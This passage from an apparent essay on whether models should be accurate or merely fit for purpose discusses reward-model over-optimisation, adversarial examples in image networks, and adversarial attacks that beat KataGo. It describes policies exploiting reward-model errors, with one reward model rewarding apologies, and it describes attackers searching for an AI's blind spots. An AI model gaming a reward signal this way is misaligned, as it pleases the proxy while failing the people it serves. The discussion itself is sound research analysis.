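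One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the smaller model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower than the sponge. But out of 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model rated higher than the sponge. The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment doesn't measure any further loss from the gold model's own mistakes, a limitation they acknowledge.

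Over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

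More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that under simplified assumptions the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Raising K much beyond log M therefore brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak gold scores closely, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 per cent.

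### Was the purpose too narrow?

Someone who judges models by their usefulness can say that people described the purpose too narrowly in all three cases. The image networks were adequate for labelling unaltered photographs, KataGo for beating opponents who play normally, and the reward models for ranking ordinary answers. People then used them for something more demanding. The remedy is to include the new cases in the purpose and to train and test for them.

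This reading works best for the image networks. Many of the hidden features really do predict the label, so a network that uses them isn't wrong about the photographs. Developers had asked only for accurate labels, but they also wanted the labels to stay the same when an image changes slightly. Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability to small changes a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes count as small. Developers can add the missing requirement by training a network on the worst small changes to each image. This training can reduce accuracy on normal photographs, as we would expect if the discarded features carried information, and it gives no assurance about changes outside the set used in training. Adversarial bugs are also mistakes even by the original standard of accurate labels.

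Defenders of correctness explain the Go case better. The purpose was always to win at Go, including games with rings. The training games were too narrow, but adding the missing cases didn't solve the problem, because new attackers kept finding rings that the defended programs misjudged. A human beginner doesn't need a list of rings, since the definition of a liberty covers all of them. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo would beat the beginner in a normal game but apparently lacks the beginner's correct concept of a liberty.

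Both readings explain part of the reward model case. Usefulness explains why the same reward model can help when a program chooses from 10 answers and do harm when it chooses from 60,000, since whether a model is adequate depends on how it is used. The usual remedies also concern use, such as stopping the training early or collecting new comparisons as the answers change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises testing the final system on human judgements that were not used in its training.

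Developers always intended to train against the reward model, but they couldn't list the problem cases in advance because the answers that training turns up depend on the reward model's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that β falls as reward models get larger, so better reward models tolerate more optimization pressure, as defenders of correctness would expect. It is harder to say what a perfectly correct reward model would match, because people disagree about answers and sometimes prefer one that only looks right.

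### Purposes that nobody has listed

Defenders of correctness can generalize from the Go case. Nobody can list everything a model will be used for, or everyone who might try to exploit it. A model fitted to a list of purposes may be wrong about anything the list doesn't test, as value-equivalent planning models can be. An accurate model will still give the right answers to questions nobody expected, including those from later users such as the unknown researchers in Wallis's microbiome example.

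No model can be accurate about everything, so its maker has to decide what to leave out, and that requires some idea of how people will use it. But the maker doesn't need a complete list of uses. Some facts matter for many purposes, such as the number of liberties a group has in Go, so it is reasonable to get those right first.

According to Wu, counting liberties correctly would use more of the network's capacity, and the improvement would almost never matter in normal play. The flawed count is a sensible tradeoff for an amateur who wants a practice partner, but a poor one for anyone with money at stake in the program's games.

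The argument also depends on a stricter kind of accuracy than people usually measure. If Wu is right, KataGo's count was correct in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, but that did not protect it from an opponent looking for the exceptions. Random testing finds such exceptions slowly. A tester needs about 3,000 random cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000, and about three million for one that occurs once in a million.

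Deliberately searching for errors can reveal them much faster than ordinary use does. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it. However, a search that finds no errors is weaker evidence than one that finds some. After nine rounds of training, the defended KataGo could beat all nine attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues still found a new attacker that beat it, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into training the defended KataGo.
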